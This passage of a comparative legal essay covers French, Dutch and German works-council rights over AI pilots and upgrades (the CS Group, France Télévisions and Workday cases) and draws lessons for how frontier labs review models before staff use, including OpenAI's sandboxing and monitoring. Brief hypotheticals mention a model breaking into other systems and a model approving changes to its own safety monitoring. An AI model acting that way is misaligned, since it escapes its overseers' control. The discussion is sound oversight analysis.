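The Dutch statute may change. In an April 2026 letter (SER, 2026), a committee of the Social and Economic Council told the labour minister that the Works Councils Act does not yet cover AI sufficiently. It suggested giving works councils a right to information when an employer puts into use a system that EU law classes as high-risk. This would help councils, but employers and councils would again argue over whether a pilot counts as putting a system into use.

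### Three things "reversible" can mean

An employer that calls its pilot reversible may mean that it can switch the tool off, that it can undo what the tool has done, or that it has not yet decided to keep the tool. Any one of these can be true without the others, and courts have treated them very differently.

An employer that introduces a tool without consultation has a weak defence if it argues only that the tool can be switched off. The judges in Nanterre and Créteil ordered companies to suspend AI tools, so the companies must have been able to switch them off, but both judges still held that consultation should have come first. According to Flentge, the Enterprise Chamber's 2009 ruling makes this defence insufficient in the Netherlands too. Flentge adds that all decisions are reversible by definition, since nobody makes them for eternity. If being able to stop were a sufficient defence,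 employers could introduce almost any software without consultation.

Whether the decision can be undone matters for the remedy. A court can protect a late consultation by suspending a tool only if the organisation can work without it for a while. A lab would have to withdraw access to a new model and have everyone return to the previous one. This should be technically simple in most cases, but the lab might not be willing to do it in the middle of a large project.

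**Its effects can be undone.** The company could delete the Paris time-recording platform in an afternoon, but managers who had seen that one employee took twice the standard time would still know it. Flentge's examples of pilots include trial opening hours and temporary extra powers for certain jobs. If an employer tries late opening for three months, it can restore the old hours the next day, but staff will already have worked those evenings. Such effects can matter even when they are temporary, which is a good reason to treat direct effects on employees as a separate ground for involving the council, as Flentge does.

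Taken literally, though, the test would forbid every trial, since no employer can give back the hours that people spend on one. The French rule on minor temporary measures avoids this because the seriousness of the effects counts as well as whether they last. The Enterprise Chamber took a practical view of uncertain effects in a July 2022 case about NS Reizigers, the passenger railway. The company had decided to take away chief conductors' powers as special investigating officers, and its works council said that the company should first have studied how far those powers prevented trouble and made people feel safe. The Chamber disagreed because such a study would have been difficult to do beforehand, the company could absorb somewhat larger effects than it expected, and it had promised to monitor them. Vestering, who reports the case, acted in it as a lawyer.

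A lab could similarly defend starting internal use before it knows everything about a model by saying that it will monitor the results and correct mistakes. This may well work for faulty code, provided the lab records which code the model wrote. It works much less well if the model has sent confidential data outside the company, or if the lab has used the model's output to train a successor. NS Reizigers could rely on monitoring because the effects it feared were of a kind and size it could deal with afterwards. A lab would have to show the same about its model's effects, and would need at least some assessment of the model before staff began using it.

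**The decision is still open in practice.** The Paris order and the Dutch rulings on contracts are mostly about this. One objection is that a pilot can settle a decision that remains formally open, because by the end the company has paid for licences and its staff have got used to the tool. Flentge argues that a council giving advice after a pilot is commenting on a situation that already exists and has been shown to work, so it only appears to have influence.

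That argument is persuasive, but it doesn't distinguish between two reasons a company might keep a tool after a trial. One is that the trial showed the tool works, and it would be odd to object to that evidence influencing the decision. The other is that going back would be expensive and embarrassing, which is pressure created by the trial and not evidence that the tool works. At the end of a pilot, both reasons favor keeping the tool, and an outsider will find it hard to tell which one decided the matter.

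One way to separate them is to fix the standard for success in advance. Flentge advises councils to agree with the employer on criteria and an evaluation date before the pilot starts, and to include both in the request for advice or consent. The criteria then become a condition of the employer's own decision, and the pilot must stop if it fails to meet them. Flentge allows more flexibility in pilots that the council itself proposes, where missing some of the criteria need not end the trial and both sides may revise them as they learn more. The same flexibility in an employer's pilot would considerably weaken the requirement to stop.

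The pension fund's exit clause similarly made the financial commitment reversible, but a contractual right to leave a supplier does not reverse changes in staff habits. After some months, staff may have forgotten the old procedure, or the people who knew it best may have moved to other jobs. Vestering describes the decision in *Assa Abloy* as announced, with no suggestion that the department had already moved. The case therefore shows that an employer can reconsider a plan after announcing it, but it is weaker evidence that staff and managers can reconsider a tool after months of daily use.

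The objection is also stronger against a right to advise than against a right of consent. In an advice case, the Enterprise Chamber checks the procedure strictly but leaves the employer considerable freedom on the substance, so an employer that has spent heavily on a pilot can present the cost of turning back as a sensible reason to continue. Vestering explains that if a council with a right of consent refuses and the employer asks a judge for permission, the judge weighs both sides' arguments and does not find the refusal unreasonable if they are equally strong. The employer would then need weighty business reasons, and might well try to count the money already spent among them.

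Whether the organisation has kept a usable alternative is a better sign of commitment than whether it has spent money, since even a modest trial costs something. A lab that still runs its previous model, and could keep to its project schedules without the new one, can plausibly say that it has not committed itself. If it has retired the old model and set deadlines it can meet only with the new one, the decision is closed for practical purposes, even if management has yet to make it formally.

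## Reliance on a tool in decisions, and new versions of old tools

An organisation that replaces one tool with another can argue that it is introducing nothing new, because its staff already had something similar. Two French interim orders dealt with this defence, and they also give the best support for the test of reliance in decisions. Both orders concern consultation rather than consent.

### CS Group: similar software, heavier reliance

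CS Group France works in information systems and software and has 2,241 employees. Two of its business units used Whoz, a program in which employees entered their skills and generated CVs. The licence was due to end on 7 November 2025, and management planned to replace Whoz with two other programs, Napta and Cornerstone Skills. On 17 September, management informed the central CSE, which represents employees across the whole company, of the plan. The CSE asked for a consultation the same day and went to court in November. The company then paused the deployment until the judge ruled.

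According to the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) (no. 25/02856), the company argued that Whoz already used AI to help generate CVs, suggest skills and search by synonym. The company said that the new programs did much the same and that using them would remain optional for employees. The CSE replied that the AI in the new programs performed at an unprecedented level, but its evidence came from the vendors' websites. The company produced the contracts and an email in which Napta listed the functions it had set up for CS Group: central profiles of people's skills and experience, a search engine to find employees who fit a project or a client's need, and the export of CVs.

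The judge mostly agreed with the company about the technology. Whoz had already used AI, and its new functions did not go substantially beyond the old ones, although an email from Napta was weak evidence about a different vendor's product.

The company lost because of what management had told the CSE in September. According to the minutes, management had not presented the programs as optional. It said that managers would encourage their teams to use them and that adoption would be "inevitable". The programs would affect all employees, whereas Whoz had affected only two business units. Managers would use the data in annual reviews and staff evaluations, and to help them choose people for projects and decide what training to offer. Management also said it had not used Whoz in individual reviews. The judge concluded that the company was introducing new technologies that affected working conditions,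 and had to consult the CSE.

Employees themselves would supply much of the data in these programs, and as far as the order shows, a manager would still conduct each review and pick each team. The reliance that mattered was therefore ordinary. An employee who had carelessly filled in a profile to produce a CV might now miss a project because of it, even if the software worked the same way as before.

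The judge did not say whether reliance would have been enough without the wider use. CMS treats two facts as decisive: the extension to all staff and the use of the data in important personnel processes. If CS Group had kept the new programs in the same two business units but started using them in annual reviews, the change would have affected fewer people, each with more at stake. It would be odd if the company could skip the consultation because fewer people were affected. The case for consultation would look weaker if the company had given everyone the programs only to produce CVs.

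The judge ordered the company to open a consultation and to suspend the deployment until the consultation ended. Each order carried a penalty of €500 a day, starting one month after formal service of the decision and running for at most 90 days. The company therefore risked a total of €90,000. The CSE had asked for €1,000 a day. It had also asked the judge to make the company cooperate with an expert the CSE had appointed, but that request belonged in a different procedure.

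### France Télévisions: one tool suspended, another allowed

Five months earlier, on 2 September 2025, a judge in Paris had ruled on two AI tools at the public broadcaster France Télévisions (no. 25/53278). The company had informed its central CSE about both but refused to consult it on either.

Mediagen is a platform that lets staff use generative AI models from outside suppliers without exposing the company's data. About 800 people had used it since the second quarter of 2024, and the company planned to offer it to everyone. Raiponse is a chatbot that answers employees' questions about personnel matters. It had been available to all staff since November 2022, and in March 2025 the company put a second version into service, which had reached 1,500 employees by the time of the case. If the need for consultation had depended on the number of users, Raiponse would have been more likely to require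 it.

The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025) treated Mediagen as a first introduction of new technology, even though hundreds of people had been using it for about a year, because the company had not consulted the CSE when it first offered the platform in 2024. The company described Mediagen as a simple interface that nobody had to use. It had noticed staff connecting to AI websites from their work computers and wanted to make this safer. The judge reasoned that, whatever individuals had done on their own, the company was now giving staff access to generative AI, which was plainly a new technology. Mediagen also did more than provide access, because staff could build their own assistants to automate everyday tasks such as drafting and summarising.

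The judge admitted that nobody yet knew exactly how Mediagen would affect jobs, but held that potential effects were enough. The judge relied on a change to the Labour Code, which until the end of 2017 required consultation on an "important" project to introduce new technology that was likely to affect employment, qualifications, pay, training or working conditions. The current article mentions only "the introduction of new technologies". In the judge's view, a project no longer has to be important, and the technology need only be likely to affect workers in some way. Loiseau, writing for CMS, reads the change more narrowly, arguing that lawmakers no longer needed the list once the 2017 reform had merged two staff bodies that examined different kinds of effect, but that a CSE must still explain how the technology would affect employees in practice.

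The company won on Raiponse. Version 2 replaced the older language technology with a large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots. According to the company's documents, it covered more topics, gave more detailed answers, and could summarise, translate and help with drafting. The judge nonetheless found that the new version only added topics and documents, and that the CSE had not established, "or even precisely alleged", a change of technology or new functions likely to affect workers. The CSE had already given an opinion on version 1 in June 2022, and the judge saw no need for another.

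The CSE's most concrete worry was that the chatbot might misinterpret the rules and lead employees to give up rights they had. Employees who use the chatbot to decide what to claim are also relying on it. The judge answered that version 1 had been correct about 85% of the time, so the risk was not new. This answers the worry only in part, because the order gives no accuracy figure for version 2. An older chatbot often picks from answers that people wrote in advance, and when it fails, the answer may visibly miss the question. A language model can compose a wrong answer that fits the question, which an employee is less likely to check. Version 2 may well have been more accurate overall, but the figure for version 1 is not evidence of that.

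For Mediagen, the judge gave the company 15 days from formal service to open a consultation, with a penalty of €1,500 for each day of delay after that, for up to six months. The company also had to suspend the deployment until it had properly consulted the CSE, with a penalty of €1,500 per day and per infringement over the same period. The judge refused the CSE's request for a €10,000 advance on damages because the company had told the CSE about the platform and believed it did not have to consult, and its duty to consult was open to serious argument.

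The order does not specify whether the 800 existing users had to stop. It suspends the "deployment" of Mediagen, whereas the Créteil judge had suspended the use of the tools. A lab, too, would find it easier to stop giving a new model to more engineers than to take it away from those already using it.

On 30 September 2026, a managers' union at RATP, the Paris transport operator, filed a formal complaint that management had neither informed nor consulted staff representatives about its deployment of AI. ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026) reports that management then had five working days to meet the union.

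### When an upgrade needs a new consultation

| | Napta and Cornerstone Skills | Mediagen | Raiponse version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tool | Whoz, which already used AI | None from the employer | Version 1, with older language technology |
| People affected | All staff, up from two business units | About 800, with all staff to follow | Staff with personnel questions, as before |
| Purpose | CVs, plus reviews, evaluation and project assignment | Open-ended | Answers to personnel questions, as before |
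| Earlier consultation | The order mentions none | None | Opinion in June 2022 |
| Result | Consultation and suspension | Consultation and suspension | No new consultation |

The results suggest that an employer should consult again if a new version changes what people use the tool for or whom it affects, and that a change in the technology matters less. CS Group had to consult even though its new software was technically close to the old. France Télévisions could add a large language model to its chatbot without consulting again.

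Neither judge stated this rule, and the Paris order's result fits it better than its wording does. The Paris judge found that the CSE had not shown a change of technology, and did not say that such a change would be irrelevant. An engineer would probably disagree with that finding, since the company itself had explained that it was replacing one kind of language technology with another. With better evidence, a CSE might persuade another judge that such a replacement is enough. The Paris Court of Appeal's later ruling, which Flichy Grangé describes, could help the CSE, because the court counts any technology new to the company as new technology.

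CMS also reads the CS Group order as putting a tool's effects ahead of its technical novelty. It remarks, with some irony, that a CSE apparently needs no new technology to be consulted on the introduction of new technologies. That objection is fair as a reading of the statute, but the programs were at least new to the employees outside the two business units. And if only new technology required consultation, an employer could introduce a harmless version of a tool first and add the serious uses later without consulting the CSE.

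Loiseau approves of the Raiponse ruling and proposes a general test for upgrades. Writing for CMS, he says that an employer need not, in principle, consult again until someone has shown that the existing system has changed substantially. He draws on the EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which covers people who find work through apps. The directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives when introducing automated monitoring or decision-making systems, and when substantially changing the *use* of those systems.

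The directive's wording suits these cases better than Loiseau's. CS Group has a good defence if the test is whether the system has changed substantially, because the judge found that its functions had not. But the company loses if a substantial change in use is enough, because software for producing CVs was about to be used to inform people's evaluations.

The earlier consultation also matters. The CSE had examined Raiponse in 2022, so its opinion could also cover version 2. It had never examined Mediagen, and a year of use did not make up for that. An organisation that skips the first consultation therefore cannot defend the next version by saying that little has changed. The same principle would suit a safety rule. A lab could reasonably say that the review of the previous model covers a small update, if it reviewed that model for the uses it now has in mind.

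An upgrade can also leave an employer unable to return to the old version. France Télévisions told the judge that it could not suspend version 2 of Raiponse because the supplier had stopped maintaining version 1 on 28 February 2025, days before version 2 went into service. The judge did not have to decide whether this was a good excuse. When the CSE voted to sue in April, the company already had no supported version to return to. If a court accepted the excuse, an employer could protect an upgrade from suspension by letting support for the old version lapse.

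### A stronger model behind the same interface

The rule works fairly well for a tool with a narrow purpose. If France Télévisions replaced the model in Raiponse again, with a far more capable one, the chatbot would still answer questions about leave and pay. Its answers might be better, and the personnel department might eventually need fewer people, but employees would mostly use the chatbot as before.

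Mediagen is a harder case. Its users work with outside suppliers' models and build their own assistants, so the tool's purpose is whatever they find the models good for. Suppose an early model can tidy up a paragraph, and its successor, in the same chat window, can research a subject, write the article and check it. The company has not announced a new purpose or added users, so the rule gives it no reason to consult the CSE again, but within a few months a journalist may be handing over most of an assignment to the new model.

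The change can also begin with the supplier. In the Copilot 365 case, according to Numeum's *Lettre « Social »* (2026), the employer argued that it had launched no project because Microsoft had added the chatbot to licences the organisation already held. The judge decided the case on other grounds, including the trial's small effect on the work. But the argument will come up again, since suppliers regularly add AI to software that offices already have.

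A judge could preserve the rule by treating a new ability as a new function. The Paris judge asked whether version 2 added functions likely to affect workers, and that test does not require a function to be a separate feature in the interface. If a model can now complete a task that people used to do themselves, a judge could say that the tool has gained a function. This reading would cover the journalist's case, but it would also cover a great many updates, and a consultation that takes one or two months is hard to fit around a supplier that changes its models several times a year. The rule would need a threshold, perhaps Loiseau's "substantial" change, and someone would have to test whether the model had crossed it, which neither judge had to do.

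There is another reason for a safety rule not to copy the Raiponse ruling. In labour law, a tool that people use exactly as before probably changes little about their working conditions. But a more capable model can be more dangerous even if people use it for the same purpose. An engineer may ask it to fix the same kind of fault as last month, with the same interface and permissions, while the new model can now break into other systems. Labs should therefore treat a large gain in ability as a reason for review, even if nothing else has changed.

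The CS Group order helps with the opposite case, in which the model stays the same and the organisation relies on it more. A lab might have a model suggest changes to its safety monitoring, with an engineer approving each one, and some months later let the same model approve them. A rule that applied only to new or more capable models would not cover this step, although the model's mistakes could now take effect without anyone noticing. An employer in CS Group's position had to consult before a similar step, when its software had barely improved.

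### Judging reliance before it happens

Both judges worked from what the employer planned, or from what the tool would make possible, and neither measured how much anyone relied on it. At CS Group the relevant uses had not yet begun. France Télévisions had about a year of experience with Mediagen, but the order contains no figures on how often the 800 users opened it or what they did with the results.

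Most of the evidence came from the employers' own documents. At CS Group, the decisive evidence was the minutes of the September meeting, which contradicted the company's later claim that employees would be free to ignore the programs. For Mediagen, the judge used a company presentation that gave the tool's aims as faster content creation and greater operational efficiency. The September 2024 minutes of a committee on new technologies mentioned risks to jobs and to the quality and meaning of work. Other company documents described the assistants that staff could build.

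Training also served as evidence. Staff had to complete a course before they could open Mediagen, and the judge inferred that the course would lead more people to use the platform and so increase its effects. The documents mentioned no training for version 2 of Raiponse, which supported the view that little had changed. But the Copilot employer offered training too, so a course may show that a tool will change people's work or only that the employer is careful.

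A CSE that has only general questions is in a much weaker position, as Konbini's was in the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026). The CSEs of CS Group and France Télévisions relied on a different ground, the introduction of new technology, but they also had documents in which management described what the tools were for.

Measuring reliance would be more accurate than going by management's plans, because staff may ignore a tool that management called inevitable or come to depend on an optional one. A company could record how often managers choose the first person the search engine suggests, and a lab could count how much of a model's code engineers accept without changes. But these figures exist only after people have started to rely on the tool, which is too late for a consultation or safety review that should come first. German law avoids part of this problem for monitoring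 tools because its test is what a tool is suitable for, whatever the employer intends.

An employer that has read these orders may describe its next tool as optional and say as little as possible about reviews, but it still has to get people to use the tool. A program for assigning people to projects is of little use if half of them leave their profiles empty, so management at CS Group had good reason to tell managers to promote it. A lab that wants its researchers to rely on a new model will have to announce it, write instructions and grant it access to systems, all of which leaves records. The CSE of CS Group knew what management had said because its members were present when management said it. People outside a lab usually aren't present for such discussions, so they would need some right to see the records before a test of planned reliance could work.

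## The German rule of consent before introduction

In Germany, an employer needs the works council's consent before introducing software that can monitor employees, even if management has little interest in monitoring them. The first question is therefore what the tool can do, whereas the French judges had to decide how far the employer had gone in introducing it. The German works council has a right of codetermination in the strict sense, while the French CSE has only a right to be heard.

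The rule, in section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, covers the "introduction and use" of technical devices "intended" to monitor the behaviour or performance of employees. According to Hornung and Lurtz (2018), it has been settled case law since a decision in volume 27 of the Federal Labour Court's official reports (BAGE 27, 256) that "intended" includes any device objectively suitable for monitoring. The Dutch statute has the same effect because it includes the words "suitable for".

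### What the tool can record

The Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, applied the test to a single function of a website on 13 December 2016 (1 ABR 7/15). *Ausgewählte Rechtsprechung zur Mitbestimmung des Betriebsrats im Zusammenhang mit mobiler Arbeit* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2021), a survey by the German parliament's research service, summarises the case. The court held that an employer's Facebook page was not in itself a monitoring device, because Facebook's standard functions did not let the employer analyse data about individual employees. But the employer had also switched on a function that let visitors post comments, which could name an employee or describe an incident in enough detail for the employer to work out who was involved. That function required the works council's consent, because data that an employer can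 attribute to individuals may make them feel watched.

This reasoning did not depend on the number of employees involved or how long the page had been running. One setting brought the page within the council's right, so the right can also apply to an update. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) lists updates and later extensions of a tool's functions among the events that require the council's involvement. In the Raiponse case, the Paris judge asked whether new functions were likely to affect workers in some way. A German court would ask more narrowly whether the functions produced data about identifiable employees.

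The requirement of consent before introduction applies only if the employer is introducing something new. The regional labour court of Hesse held in interim proceedings on 18 June 2020 (5 TaBVGa 74/20) that a move to mobile work did not trigger no. 6 where employees kept the equipment they already used in the office.

A works council can apply this test early. It can read the product's documentation to find out what the software logs, without waiting for staff to use the tool or guessing what management has decided. A safety rule based on what a model can do would have the same advantage. The drawback is that the test is very broad, since most office software records who did what and when.

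### ChatGPT in private accounts

The test can also miss tools that change people's work considerably. On 16 January 2024 (14 January according to Fingerle and Schubert 2024), the Hamburg Labour Court decided a case about ChatGPT and similar tools (24 BVGa 1/24). A global manufacturer of medical technology wanted to let its staff use generative AI and published guidelines on its intranet. The law firm Loschelder (2024) reports that use was voluntary and that employees who wanted to use the tools had to open private accounts and access them through a web browser. Fingerle and Schubert add that employees paid for the accounts themselves. The works council sought an interim order prohibiting the use of AI and removing the guidelines from the intranet.

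The council lost. No. 6 did not apply because the employer could not see what employees did in their private accounts. The AI company might well record every question, but the employer could not use those records to monitor anyone without access to them. The council's claim under no. 1 of the same section, which covers rules on order and conduct in the workplace, failed because the guidelines concerned how people did their work, which the courts treat as a separate matter. The court also rejected a claim under no. 7, on health and safety, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council*.

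This was a first-instance decision in interim proceedings, so other courts may not follow its reasoning on no. 1. In July 2026, Covington still advised employers to agree clear rules on the use of AI tools with the works council under no. 1 before implementation. The reasoning on no. 6 looks more secure because it follows from the suitability test. It also suggests that the result would probably have been different if employees had used company accounts that let management see who used the tool and for what.

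That produces an odd incentive. A German employer that set up a secure platform like France Télévisions' Mediagen, with individual log-ins, would probably need its council's consent. An employer that sent staff to private accounts might not, even though it would have less control over what they pasted into them. The effect on people's work could be the same in both cases. No. 6 protects employees from monitoring, and a tool can take over half of somebody's writing without monitoring them.

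### Trial runs with real and invented data

A tool needs consent if it is suitable for monitoring, but the employer still has to know when a test becomes an "introduction". According to Taylor Wessing, the employer must involve the works council if the test system contains real data about employees, but need not do so for the time being if it contains only invented "dummy" data. Covington's later deadline, "productive use", seems to allow a test beforehand, perhaps even one with real data.

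Both positions come from law firms that advise employers, and neither is a court ruling. None of the German decisions described here settles whether a test is an introduction under no. 6, so an employer should treat the question as open.

Taylor Wessing's position fits the purpose of the rule better. Once real records are in the system, somebody can look up an employee and compare them with a colleague, even if the company calls the system a test. Invented records prevent this, but the software still records the performance of the real employees testing it if it logs who signed in, how long they worked and how many errors they made. An employer that relies on dummy data would be wise to turn such logging off or use test accounts that it cannot trace to individuals.

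Germany's data protection authorities have gone further than the labour courts in dividing a software project into stages. Terwedow, Bock and Rudolph (2024), in *Arbeitsrecht und Datenschutz bei der erfolgreichen Implementierung von IT-Systemen*, a presentation by the consultancy Deloitte and its law firm, summarise the authorities' guidance:

| Stage | Conditions | Personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Function test | Testers only, in an isolated environment | None; anonymised or dummy data |
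| Integration and acceptance test | Near-real environment, described scenarios, short periods | Only in exceptional cases |
| Pilot | Real operation, limited in time and scope, with a stated purpose and goal | Requires a security concept and a risk analysis |
| Regular operation | Management has approved the system | Data protection law applies in full |

The authorities classify a pilot as real operation on a small scale and expect a risk analysis if it involves personal data. They reserve the word "test" for the two earlier stages. This guidance concerns data protection, so it does not determine when a works council must consent. But it is more precise than anything in the French orders, where a "test" could mean a demonstration for a few specialists or several months of work by whole departments. A frontier lab could sort its activities in a similar way. Running a model on prepared problems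 in a sealed environment resembles a function test, while letting a team of engineers use it on the company's code for a month is a pilot.

Dummy data may not reveal the faults a company is looking for. A presentation by Terwedow and colleagues gives examples from moving personnel records into Workday, a cloud-based system for managing staff. The transfer dropped every phone number in India, gave German numbers the country code twice, and swapped first names and surnames in China. Such faults come from peculiarities of the old systems, which a test designer would not reproduce in invented records without knowing about them. A company therefore loads its data several times, correcting errors after each round. In the presentation's illustration, data quality rises from 75% to 85% and then 90%.

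The argument is sound, even though consultants who install Workday have an interest in easy access to client data. But it does not show that a company needs every category of data about every employee. For example, a company can check whether phone numbers arrive intact without transferring salaries.

### The Workday litigation

A German manufacturer of dental technology transferred salary data, and the resulting dispute lasted more than seven years. The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) sets out the facts in *Datenverarbeitung im Arbeitsverhältnis* (2022), its order referring the case to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2017 the company's American parent group planned to introduce Workday in all its companies. Between 24 April and 18 May, the German company copied staff data from its existing software to a server in the United States to fill the new system. The data included salaries,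 home addresses, dates of birth, marital status, and social security and tax numbers.

The company and its works council signed an agreement on the test only on 3 July, more than six weeks after the last of these transfers. It was a works agreement, a written agreement between an employer and its council, and its title described it as one of toleration ("Duldung"). It shows in some detail how a council can consent to a trial without consenting to the tool:

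- The council agreed to "provisional" operation until the two sides had concluded a final agreement, and until 31 August 2017 at the latest.
- The company could not introduce Workday as a production system before that final agreement.
- During the test, it could produce reports only for test purposes, and could not use Workday for standard personnel processes such as performance reviews, hiring, dismissals or pay.
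- It could not use the system to monitor individual employees, or use the resulting data against them in court without the council's consent.
- An annex listed the data it could transfer, such as names, start dates, workplaces and work contact details.

If there was no final agreement by the end of August, either side could call in a conciliation committee. The trial was meant to last two months but took almost nineteen, as the parties extended the test agreement several times, the last time to 31 January 2019. They reached a final agreement in conciliation proceedings on 23 January.

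The agreement combined several ideas that the French judges used separately. It had an end date, as the Copilot trial did. Its ban on personnel decisions ruled out the kind of reliance that decided the CS Group case, and it made the move to full operation a separate decision. The end date proved the weakest of these terms, because the parties could keep moving it. The ban applied however long the test ran, so as long as the company respected it, a long test did not turn into ordinary use. A lab could adopt a similar term for a new model, for example by letting engineers compare code it writes with their own but not put that code into the company's systems.

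The chair of the works council sued the company for damages in a personal capacity. He argued that dummy data would have been enough for the test and that the company had in any case transferred more data than the annex allowed. He also complained that there was no plan for deleting the test data, and the quoted terms of the agreement do not mention deletion. He sought about €3,000, only for the period from 25 May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply, to the end of March 2019.

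Courts in Ulm and Baden-Württemberg dismissed the claim. The Baden-Württemberg court held on 25 February 2021 (17 Sa 37/20) that a works agreement could provide the legal basis for using real data in the test, but that the general provisions of data protection law could not, because a test is not necessary for managing staff. The Court of Justice ruled on 19 December 2024 (C-65/23) that a works agreement cannot legitimise data processing that the GDPR forbids, according to CMS's *EuGH*. A council's consent is therefore not enough to make a test lawful.

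On 8 May 2025, the Federal Labour Court (8 AZR 209/21) awarded the employee €200 for loss of control over their data. According to Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), the court's annual report, an employer may have a legitimate interest in testing software with real personal data if dummy data cannot achieve the purpose of the test. But if a works agreement contains a complete list of the data for the test, a court can't normally assume that the employer needed to transfer more. The company had agreed that names and work contact details were enough, so it was hard to argue that it also needed tax numbers. Even a brief loss of control can count as damage if the person proves that they suffered some actual harm, however slight.

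Bundesarbeitsgericht's *8 AZR 209/21* awarded the employee interest on the €200 but ordered the employee to pay all the costs of the first instance and fourteen fifteenths of the costs of the two appeals. An award this small will hardly deter a large company unless many employees claim at once.

The court also did not rule on codetermination. The works council had consented to the test, so the court did not have to decide whether the company needed that consent. CMS stresses that data protection falls outside no. 6, citing a decision of the regional labour court of Hesse of 5 December 2024 (5 TaBV 4/24). On no. 6, the case shows only that one employer and its council negotiated consent for a "provisional" start and treated the production system as a further step that needed its own agreement. This approach lies somewhere between Taylor Wessing's advice and Covington's.

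### Planning, conciliation and injunctions

An employer may have to tell the works council about a test even if it does not yet need consent, because the duty to inform under section 90 of the Act begins at the planning stage. According to Covington, the employer must explain how a planned AI system works, what it is for and how it will affect employees, then consult the council on those effects before the rollout. A 2021 reform added AI to this section by name because lawmakers expected early involvement to make staff more willing to trust and accept the technology.

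Section 90 does not depend on whether a tool can monitor anyone, so it can apply to systems that no. 6 leaves out, but it gives the council only a right to information and consultation. For a monitoring tool, the council first learns of the plan under section 90, while the employer can still change it, and later gives or refuses consent under no. 6, when it knows more. If the employer plans a pilot as the first stage of an introduction, the duty to inform should arise before the pilot, whichever view of no. 6 is correct.

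If the council refuses consent, the dispute can go to the conciliation committee. The employer and the council appoint equal numbers of members and must agree on an impartial chair, whose view is likely to matter most because the sides are balanced. The council can therefore take the dispute to a neutral body before the tool is introduced, which is less than a veto but much more than a CSE can do. Terwedow and colleagues note that one side can force the other into conciliation over a specific IT system, but not over a framework agreement for all the company's systems. Many companies still sign such frameworks voluntarily to avoid negotiating the same points each time.

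If an employer goes ahead without consent, the council can seek an injunction in interim proceedings. Covington adds that the measure may be legally ineffective in the meantime, so a court might find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the AI system. A French suspension ends when the consultation ends, but a German one can last until the parties agree or the committee decides, which gives the employer a much stronger reason to negotiate.

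A German employer also cannot avoid the consent requirement by putting the tool into use first. The statute covers the "use" of a device as well as its introduction, and according to Covington, the council can claim its right even over a system installed before the company had a works council. The moment of introduction therefore matters less than in France. An employer that misjudges it still has to obtain consent, and may have to switch the tool off in the meantime.

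### The dispute over delay

Employers complain that this process takes too long. The law firm Orrick writes in *German Government Reform Package* (2026) that the right under no. 6 often creates considerable administrative work and can delay digital projects. Bitkom (2021), the association of Germany's digital industry, wanted lawmakers to cut no. 6 back to its "actual purpose", presumably so that it would cover only tools that employers intend to use for monitoring. In September 2026, dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reported that employers wanted to restrict and speed up the involvement of works councils in certain cases, to give themselves more freedom in crises and restructuring. The metalworkers' union IG Metall replied the next day that works councils protect employees' health and rights and that the law should strengthen the councils, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026).

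The union defends the right in its reply but doesn't really address the complaint about time. Employers have a fair point about the rule's breadth. If nearly every program keeps a log, a rule based on suitability for monitoring can require negotiations over software that nobody would think of using to watch staff, and again over its updates. But Bitkom's remedy would make the rule depend on the employer's intention, which is hard to prove.

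The Workday case gives some support to both sides. The parties reached a final agreement almost seventeen months after their first deadline, the kind of delay employers have in mind. But the council let the test continue throughout, while the company began transferring data before there was any agreement and then sent more than the agreement permitted. Standard terms for a provisional start, with a short list of permitted data and a ban on using the system for personnel decisions, might save more time than narrowing the council's right of consent.

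The government has so far avoided choosing. In *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (Bundesregierung, 2 July 2026), the governing coalition promised that companies would be able to introduce software and updates more simply and quickly, "in line with" the works council's codetermination rights. It asked employers' associations and unions to propose how. By December, the two national confederations had agreed on a joint position on AI's opportunities for the economy but not on the role of codetermination, as *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports.

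## How frontier labs move models from research to staff use

A frontier lab usually needs nobody's consent before its engineers start working with a new model, whereas a German employer must negotiate with a works council, which can refuse, before installing monitoring software. Apart from some legal duties to report on internal use, the lab follows its own rules, which also define what counts as deployment.

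While training a model, a lab saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and an evaluation team tests some of them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. If the results are acceptable, the lab gives more employees access. They use the model for coding, data work and research, which may include research on its successor. Release, if it happens, comes last. The earlier steps can overlap, since employees can start working with an early checkpoint while the lab is still training and testing later ones.

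*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the labs' safety policies. The policies typically set times for evaluating a model, such as during training and before and after deployment. A lab that evaluates a model "before deployment" may do so before its own engineers start using it, or only before its customers do.

### OpenAI's review before staff use

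OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, "internal deployment" and "external deployment". A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, a computing environment that restricts what the model can reach. The company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it does not yet trust its training methods to make a model harmless. Internal deployment begins when employees use the model outside the sandbox for their real work, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change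 in risk because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its products.

This gives "internal deployment" a usable meaning without a formal definition. The boundary depends on what the model can reach, which the lab can check in its access records without asking what management intended. The German data protection authorities draw a similar line between a function test and a pilot.

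Before a model leaves the sandbox, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as the developer intends) and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests look for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of past work with Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave on similar tasks. OpenAI also installs the same classifiers it uses for the public, programs that detect and block help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Employees who use Codex must generally turn on a further check that sends risky actions back to them for a decision.

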